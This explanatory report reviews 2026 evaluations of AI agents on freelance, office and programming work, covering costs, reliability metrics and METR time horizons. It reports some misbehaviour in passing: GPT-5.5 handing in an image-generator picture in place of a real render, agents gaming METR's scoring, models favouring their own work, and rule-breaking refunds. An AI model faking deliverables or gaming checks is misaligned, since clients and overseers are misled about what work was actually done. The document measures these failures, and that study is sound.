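Fable 5 has two published scores because the first came from an incomplete evaluation. On 6 July the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1%, as did the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. By late July, the index's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*,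 had changed the score to 15.8%. The two scores fit 35 successes out of 218 and 38 out of 240, so the evaluators seem to have scored the remaining projects once access returned, and accepted three of them.

The difference between 15.8% and 16.1% is tiny compared with the uncertainty from using only 240 projects. Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for the automation rate, but if the projects were a random sample of similar freelance work, a 95% interval for Fable 5 would run from about 12% to 21%.

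Part of the rise came from a better set-up. By July each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, a much larger budget and the scaffold that its developer sells to programmers. A second agent, the critic, reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results but doesn't separate the effect of these changes from that of the models. The models clearly made a large difference, though, because Fable 5 did about twice as well as either GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, or better, with much the same set-up.

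Even Fable 5 failed five projects in six. The Center for AI Safety published three examples of Fable 5's work and judged that none would pass as finished. In one, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone swapped for a marquise cut, a pointed oval. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' rings, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude. Showcases rarely consist of failures, and this one gives a better idea of the typical result than a seller's demonstration would.

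The leaderboard of late July lists no model newer than Fable 5, since succeeded by Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The best agents of December 2026 probably complete more than one project in six, but how many more is unknown. Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, covers some of the later models. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* leaderboard from the autumn of 2026 shows pass rates on the exam's 122 public tasks of 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 43.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 45.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon. These rates can't be compared directly with Remote Labor Index scores because the tasks are different, but they suggest that agents kept improving after July.

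### A faked render and an automated judge

GPT-5.5's work on one architecture project was hard to judge by eye. The client had supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements of a flat. The order included a redesigned bathroom, with a 3D model and realistic pictures (renders) of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom and a misshapen 3D model with no surface detail. It had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model.

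A render is useful because a computer calculates it from a 3D model. If the model matches the room's measurements and the basin fits in the render, it will fit in the room. A generated image can't show that, however good it looks, and a client who approved this one might not discover the problem until the builder asked for dimensions. Whether GPT-5.5 was trying to deceive anyone makes little difference to completion, since the client would be paying for a design that doesn't exist.

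Someone has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to catch the fake. Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to build an automated judge, an AI agent that opened both versions in the proper programs and decided whether a client would accept the one made by the agent being tested. The researchers tuned the judge on four earlier models until it accepted about as much of their work as people did, 3.3%. They then gave it work from two models that they hadn't used in the tuning.

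The automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and people accepted 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances were wrong. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, which makes it useful for tracking progress, but its acceptance rates greatly overstate how much of the work was fit to use. According to the researchers, the judge errs because evaluating this work requires skilled use of professional software, which is also what the agents doing the work are worst at.

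The same weakness probably limits the critic. The Center for AI Safety set budgets that most runs would not exhaust, so the critic presumably passed much of the agents' work. People still rejected 84% of Fable 5's work. A seller who charged per result and let the automated judge decide what counted as a result would have billed GPT-5.5's clients for nearly three times as many projects as people accepted.

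### What an accepted project costs

A low acceptance rate might not matter to a buyer if attempts were cheap enough. The Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. Dividing the budget by the acceptance rate gives the maximum cost per accepted project.

| Model (July 2026) | Budget per project | Accepted | Highest cost per accepted project |
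|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.25% | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.33% | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | about $950 |

The professionals charged $632.60 on average, so at the full budget Fable 5 would cost about 50% more per accepted project than a human, not counting the cost of checking its failed work. Its real cost was lower because many runs ended below the cap, but the Center for AI Safety gives no average, so it is unclear how much lower. In the 2025 round, agents spent an average of $2.34 per project against a limit of $30. If Fable 5's runs averaged $50, an accepted project would cost about $316, half the professionals' average price.

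These figures are averages over many projects, but a client usually wants one project done. Suppose the client tries Fable 5 first and hires a professional if the result is unusable. At $150 an attempt, the expected bill is $150 plus 84.2% of $632.60, or about $683, which is $50 more than going straight to the professional. Trying the agent first saves money only if the attempt costs less than 15.8% of the professional's price, which is about $100 for a project at the average price and $32 at the median price of $200. This assumes that the agent is as likely to succeed at expensive projects as at cheap ones, which may not hold, given Manus's small earnings in 2025.

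The client's time spent checking work has to fit within those limits too. In 2025 the judges took 11.4 minutes on average to reach a verdict. Fable 5 needs about 6.3 attempts for each accepted project, so checking at that speed would take about 72 minutes per accepted project. A real client would probably take longer without a professional's version to compare the work with. Mazeika and colleagues also expect checking to take longer as agents' errors become harder to spot.

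The index has its own measure of savings, called autoflation, but it leaves out the cost of failed attempts. For each project it takes either the professional's price or the price of the cheapest successful agent, whichever is lower:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lower prices) ÷ (sum of the professionals' prices)

If ten projects each cost $600 with a professional and $150 to attempt with an agent, and the agent succeeds at one, the formula counts $150 for that project and $5,400 for the other nine. The total falls from $6,000 to $5,550, a saving of 7.5%. But a client who didn't know in advance which project would succeed would pay for all ten attempts, bringing the total to $1,500 plus $5,400, or $6,900, which is 15% more than without the agent.

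### Office work: GDPval and APEX-Agents

Agents look much more capable on tests of office tasks. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a prospective client, and in another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm writes a report on an insurance claim. Experts devised the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's answer with a human's and pick the one they prefer. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%, according to Brand and Burnham.

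Most newer GDPval results come from GDPval-AA, an adaptation by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and they don't show whether clients would accept the work. GDPval-AA compares models with one another and leaves out the human's work, so it produces a ranking but no acceptance rate. On 9 June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first with a rating of 1932. Later that summer, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter item, reported that Claude Opus 5 had reached 1861 on the second version of the test, more than 100 points above Fable 5. The lower number doesn't mean that models got worse, because the ratings come from different versions. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons against the other model, whether clients would accept most of its work or hardly any of it.

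APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law that each take an expert about two hours. An agent might have to work out whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, with the relevant documents mixed in with files about an unrelated client and other countries' privacy laws. An AI model marks the answers against a list of facts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%. Brand and Burnham caution that the test's makers revised tasks to make them harder for models, and that a clumsy scaffold with 79 tools may have lowered the scores.

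Brand and Burnham argue that none of these tests shows that an agent could take over a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained. The agent gets complete instructions, works once and hands in the result. It never has to find out what a client really wants, respond to feedback or take account of a company's policies and plans. They therefore think that agents with very high scores would lead professionals to mostly delegate and check work, much as coding agents have led programmers to do.

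The argument is weaker for freelance work, which often arrives as a separate project with a brief, as Brand and Burnham acknowledge. An agent that reached 90% on the Remote Labor Index would threaten many freelancers' incomes even if it couldn't do an office job. But freelancers also answer questions and make revisions, and the index doesn't cover either.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has since tested agents on tasks that come with less preparation, so the agents had to gather the context themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. In the scores published in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average, with 65% of the available marks.

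The group published a second round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). It tested six models and found that none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is another reason to distrust an agent's assessment of its own results.

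In one partial exception, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, which might satisfy a company that normally hires contractors for such work. Epoch's results come from one employer with its own standard of good work, so they can't give a general completion rate. They are still useful evidence because the models were current and somebody already needed the tasks done.

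### Why the measures disagree

| Test | Work | Judge | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | People, against a professional's work | 15.8% accepted (Fable 5, July 2026) |
| GDPval | Office tasks, mostly research and writing | People, against an expert's work | 74% won or tied (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | An AI model, against a list of facts | 30% (Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
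| Epoch AI's own work | Tasks its staff do regularly | People, against the standard for employees | No task up to standard (six models, November 2026) |

Differences between models explain little of the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index results. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 had a win-or-tie rate of 71% on GDPval at high effort and an automation rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at medium effort. More effort might have raised its Remote Labor Index score somewhat, but hardly to 71%.

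Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work tested. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, likewise attributes the disagreement between OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval consists largely of writing and research, which language models do well, while the index leaves out the main writing categories and includes video, building design and music. Brand and Burnham also noted that the index's projects are longer, but the Center for AI Safety later found that agents did no worse on the longer ones.

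There is no neutral way to choose which work to test agents on. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for selecting fields by their share of the economy. They argue that AI affects some fields far more than others, so their own 206 tasks come from areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, where they expect the best models to matter most. That makes sense for comparing expensive models but would be of little use to a firm that needs brochures. Client demand also changes, while the projects in the Remote Labor Index stay the same. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

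Some tests give partial credit. An agent can earn 65% of the marks on every one of Epoch's tasks without finishing any of them to the required standard. Agents' Last Exam reports both a partial-credit score and a pass rate, which for Gemini 4 Carbon are 77.4% and 45.9%. A high partial score may be useful to a professional who plans to finish the work, as long as the missing part is easy to find and fix, but a client who wants to hand over the whole job needs the pass rate.

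Even the ranking of the models depends on the test. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on the tasks that Kan and colleagues chose but scored well below Fable 5.2 on Epoch's. A firm considering an agent for particular work would therefore learn more than from either test by giving the agent a dozen of the firm's own past jobs and having the person who normally approves such work decide how many results to accept.

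## Reliability: whether an agent succeeds every time

An agent may succeed at a task once and fail when given the same task again. A reliable agent succeeds every time. A success rate averaged over many tasks doesn't show whether an agent is reliable.

Suppose two agents each handle 100 kinds of request for an airline, and both succeed 80% of the time. One is predictable and always solves the same 80 kinds but fails at the other 20. The other is erratic and has an 80% chance of solving any request. The airline could use the predictable agent by sending the 20 difficult kinds of request to its staff. That wouldn't work with the erratic agent, because any request might go wrong.

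Two measures distinguish these agents. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for one task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A test's score is the average over its tasks. A third measure, outcome consistency, averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's chance of success at a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if every attempt has an even chance of success.

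| | Predictable agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

A seller who quotes pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, could truthfully advertise a score over 99% for an agent that fails one customer in five. The measure is fair when someone can check several attempts and keep the best, as with code that has good tests. An airline's customers each get one attempt, so pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is more relevant to them. This measure became known through τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer service agents. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites an early τ-bench result in which agents succeeded 60% of the time on one attempt but were consistent over repeated attempts only 25% of the time.

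Identical requests can lead to different results because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Developers can turn off most of this randomness in some models, but rounding in the computers' arithmetic still varies with how busy the servers are, and one different word early on may lead the agent to a different tool. The company that hosts the model can also affect the result. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* explains that the company, which sells access to models through many hosts, runs a successor to τ-bench to compare how well the same model works on each of them.

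### The compounding-error argument

A common argument holds that agents can't be reliable at long tasks because small errors add up.

1. A task has n steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability p.
2. Failures are independent, so success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next.
3. The agent repairs none of its failures, so a single one ruins the task.
4. The agent therefore completes the task with probability pⁿ.

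An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. This may help explain why most of the company-built agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

Steps differ in difficulty and importance, though the first premise treats them all alike. When an agent changes a flight, an unnecessary search wastes a few seconds, but paying for the wrong date ruins the errand. So n should count only the steps where a mistake would spoil the result, and there may be few of them.

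Independence is also doubtful, because failures tend to cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of 100 steps each, makes no mistakes on 99 of them, and gets every step of the last one wrong. It gets 99% of steps right and completes 99% of tasks, but the formula predicts that it will complete only 37%. Whenever some tasks are harder than others, putting the average p into the formula understates the success rate. Within a single task, one mistake often causes others. This doesn't lower the predicted success rate, because a task already counts as failed after the first mistake, but it does increase the damage and make repair harder.

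The third premise is the weakest. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its failures in time, its chance of success becomes [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ. For a hundred steps at 99% each, the results are:

| Share of failures repaired | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% |

Agents now often repair their mistakes. A coding agent, for example, typically runs the program's tests, reads the error message and changes its code. In the controlled study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues made agents' tools fail at random, with timeouts and server errors. Most of the 15 models they tested kept nearly all of their accuracy, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept all of it.

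That test was quite gentle, though. Faults affected 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the test software itself then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about 2% of calls would therefore have returned an error to the agent. Those errors were also easy to notice, whereas an agent that refunds the wrong amount gets the same kind of confirmation as one that refunds the right amount. Some mistakes also can't be undone once the agent notices them, such as an error in an email it has already sent.

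The compounding-error argument still applies to mistakes that agents miss or can't undo. To complete 99% of hundred-step tasks, an agent can make only about one such mistake in every 10,000 steps. Measured success falls as tasks get longer, but the simple compounding formula doesn't predict well how fast it falls.

### How the Princeton study measures reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University presented their study at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They took its four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long measured more than just average performance. A consistent agent behaves the same way under the same conditions, a robust one copes when conditions change, and a predictable one gives a good indication of when it will fail. Safety, in the study's narrow sense, means that failures do little harm.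 The researchers divided these dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

| Dimension | Metric | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of the action sequence that differs between runs |
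| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with tool failures ÷ normal success rate, at most 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio, with renamed fields and reformatted data |
| | Wording | The same ratio, with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
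| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success has a higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity, among tasks in which it breaks a rule |

An agent can be well calibrated but have poor discrimination. If it succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, no better than chance, because it reports the same confidence whether it succeeds or fails. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination.

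The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is measured by the Brier score. Safety is left out of the average because averaging could hide a rare disaster. Outcome consistency, the metric closest to what a buyer means by "every time", makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so the individual metrics are more informative than the total.

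The researchers used two existing tests. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds, and it succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The researchers ran each task five times. They also ran the tasks with faults, altered data formats and reworded instructions, and had the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the newest is from May 2026, before Claude Fable 5.

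### Errors in the tests

Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. Some tasks referred to past dates, which made the requested change impossible.

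These errors had made agents look worse than they were. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists a success rate of 52.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 50 tasks and 71.8% on the 26 sound ones. The model's predictability score was also lower on the full set (0.56) than on the sound tasks (0.78), partly because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores online, also lists corrections the researchers made to their own work. Some agents could get the answers to GAIA questions from a file on their own computer or from websites that hosted copies, so the researchers blocked both. They also fixed the formula for outcome consistency, which had given zero to any task with mixed results. A task that an agent solves four times in five now scores 0.36. An earlier summary by Rabanser, Kapoor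 and Narayanan, *New Paper*, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which is too low because it predates this correction.

### What improved from 2024 to 2026

The oldest model in the study, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, is the baseline for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The scores in the table come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

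| | Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Agents now break far fewer rules. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one in 64% of conversations and GPT-5.5 in about 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The remaining violations are only slightly milder. Their average severity fell from 0.7 to 0.6 on a scale where a medium violation counts 0.5 and a severe one 1, though GPT-5.5 committed too few violations for a precise average.

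Calibration improved too, but perhaps mostly because success rates rose. An agent that always claimed to be 90% sure would score 0.31 for calibration at Claude 3 Haiku's success rate on τ-bench and 0.90 at GPT-5.5's. The two models actually scored 0.33 and 0.89. Rabanser and colleagues found all the agents severely overconfident on τ-bench, with only the newer Claude models doing modestly better. On GAIA, some of the improvement seems to reflect better judgement, since Claude Opus 4.5's stated confidence closely matched its results.

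Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, has improved less. GPT-5.5 did much better than Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench but hardly better on GAIA. Google's smaller models got worse on GAIA, falling from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026), although their success rate rose from 46.7% to 79.2%. The newer model's confidence would be of little use to a company that wanted to send only the doubtful cases to its staff.

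Outcome consistency barely changed on τ-bench. The comparison is unusually fair because Claude 3 Haiku fails about as often as GPT-5.5 succeeds, and the consistency formula treats success and failure alike. The published scores fit three runs per task better than the five the study describes. If there were three, Claude 3 Haiku would have had mixed results on seven of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on five. GPT-5.5 would have solved 18 or 19 tasks all three times, a pass^3 of 69% or 73%.

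On GAIA, outcome consistency fell from 0.84 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.60 for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 was far more useful. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mainly because it succeeded only 12.9% of the time. An agent with that success rate can't score below 0.55, while one with GPT-5.5's success rate could score as low as 0.07. Still, a score of 0.60 over five runs means that GPT-5.5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on between 42% and 63% of the questions. Google's smaller models improved from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.84 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so newer models aren't bound to be inconsistent.

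Rabanser and colleagues also found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that a large model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more between runs. Agents generally used the same types of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

The wording of a request also still affected success rates. The researchers had a language model rewrite the instructions the way people really type, with abbreviations, fragments and minor typos but the same meaning. This lowered GPT-5.5's success rate on GAIA from 62.8% to about 57%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 46.7% to about 32%. Most recent models lost little on τ-bench, perhaps because an airline agent has only a few possible actions and so less room to misread a request.

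*New Paper* concludes that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. Averaged over both tests, the overall reliability score was 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.87 for the best model. That gain is smaller than the rise in success rates, but it more than halved the shortfall from a perfect score, from 0.31 to 0.13. The researchers acknowledge that progress in reliability isn't necessarily slow just because it is slower than progress in accuracy, and that a straight line through their results would reach full reliability in about three years. They don't expect progress to follow a straight line, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

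Their evidence has other limits, most of which they acknowledge. Two tests cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks is a very small sample. Each test used one fairly simple scaffold, whereas products such as Claude Code have more elaborate ones that might correct more mistakes. A language model judged whether agents had broken rules, and it can make mistakes. The researchers switched off randomness where they could, which may have made agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, although the researchers chose them before running the experiments.

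### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention unless an agent is perfectly accurate, and that today's agents are far from it. They are replying to the objection that developers could simply keep making agents more capable, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can be certain of every answer. Short of perfect accuracy, two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. If one always fails at the same tasks, its developers can find and fix the causes, and its users can avoid giving it those tasks.

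According to *New Paper*, reliability would stop being an issue for unsupervised, high-stakes work once agents were 99.9% to 99.999% accurate. For a company that changes 100,000 flights, that means about 100 failures at the low end of the range and about one at the high end. The researchers doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that range.

Their reply is convincing for a buyer who can tell in advance which tasks an agent will fail. For one who can't, a higher success rate may be worth more than consistency. An erratic agent with a 99% chance of success on every task has a pass^5 of 95%, compared with 80% for the predictable agent that always fails a fifth of its tasks. Its outcome consistency is also high, at 0.96. So the objection has some force well before agents are perfect, provided the buyer can tolerate failures that occur at random 1% of the time.

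How reliable an agent must be depends partly on supervision. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be a useful assistant but not an acceptable autonomous system. A programmer who reviews a coding agent's suggestions can reject a bad one, but when an unsupervised agent issues refunds, nobody catches a wrong refund before the customer receives it.

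### Repeated tests in the summer of 2026

Toloka, a company that supplies data to AI developers, runs a test of routine business tasks in seven fields. In June 2026 the best of 18 models, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, had a pass^5 of 52%, according to Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. Its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 52%, if it always solved the same tasks, to 88%, if it was equally likely to solve each one. Toloka doesn't publish the tasks, which keeps developers from training models on them but also prevents outsiders from checking for the kind of errors that affected τ-bench.

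Toloka then tested more models, including Claude Fable 5. *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* describes it as the most capable model the company had measured, but says that the gap in comprehension remained large.

Agents do much better on small programming tasks. Ruby on Rails is a popular free toolkit for building websites, and the foundation behind it commissioned the software consultancy Evil Martians to test agents on it. The first stage has 21 small, self-contained tasks that each isolate one ability (Ruby on Rails, 2026). They include bug reports, security findings and feature requests, worded as a developer would file them. Each model attempts every task three times, and hidden checks determine whether it has succeeded.

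*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reported on 2 September that Claude Fable 5.1 had passed 58 of its 63 runs (92%) and had passed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. The one task it never passed accounts for three of the five failures. The other two failures were either on the same task or on two different ones, so Fable 5.1 passed either 19 or 18 tasks all three times. These results give a pass@3 of 95% and a pass^3 of either 90% or 86%.

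If Fable 5.1 had had the same 92% chance of passing every task, it would have passed an average of only 16 or 17 tasks in all three runs. It was closer to the predictable agent than to the erratic one. Claude Opus 5 also passed 58 runs, and both models failed the same task.

Consistent failures like this can be easier to fix. The earlier Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task whose wording resembled a report from a security test. Kryukov and Petrov suggest it mistook the task for a security problem. Fable 5.1 read the same report and fixed every fault in it.

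Three attempts are too few to establish that an agent succeeds every time. An agent with only an 80% chance of passing a task will still pass three times in a row about half the time. A tester would need about 300 consecutive successes to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time. Kryukov and Petrov caution that the number of runs is small, and report that Fable 5.1 completed around 95% of tasks in preliminary runs. The Rails tasks are also short, with a median run of 5.4 minutes for Fable 5.1.

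### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

An agent that can't complete a task does less harm if it stops and reports the problem than if it makes something up. In the autumn of 2026, Artificial Analysis published figures on a related problem, guessing at facts. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including any it declined.

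The rate varied widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) put it at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Frequent guessing is therefore avoidable in a leading model.

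These rates leave out questions a model answers correctly, so a model with a higher rate doesn't necessarily give more wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest, while another answers 40% correctly and guesses on a fifth of the rest. The first is wrong on 10% of all questions and the second on 12%.

The test also covers factual questions rather than actions. An agent changing a flight seldom has to recall an obscure fact, but it has to confirm whether the payment went through. A model that readily answers "I don't know" on a quiz may still report the flight as changed without checking the booking.

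## Duration: how long an agent can work without help

An agent that reliably changes one flight may still lose track of the task when rebooking every speaker at a conference. Sellers promise agents that can stay on task through a long piece of work without a person correcting them. Running time alone is a poor test of this, because some very long runs consist partly of waiting.

### METR's time horizon

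The evaluator METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and relies on estimates. An agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and reviewers re-score any run in which it gamed the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve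 to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the formula gives 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the formula gives 80%.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and METR says explicitly that it does not mean how long agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

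An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with full instructions, and have success criteria that a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by algorithm. The human completion times also come from people new to the project. An employee who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

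### The latest figures

In February 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for Claude Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

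Time horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a METR report from May 2026 put the best public models of that February and March at about 12 hours for 50% success and about an hour and a half for 80%. METR judged that AI companies' unreleased models probably reached at least 16 hours for 50% and three to four hours for 80%.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that figures above sixteen hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires enough tasks that the model fails, and METR (2026) acknowledged that its suite had relatively few of those left. Human completion times for the longest tasks are also more often estimated than those for shorter tasks, rather than measured.

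Models have continued to improve since then. METR examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and judged it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new evidence on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

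Two independent analyses from the autumn of 2026 re-examined METR's time horizons. One of them, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

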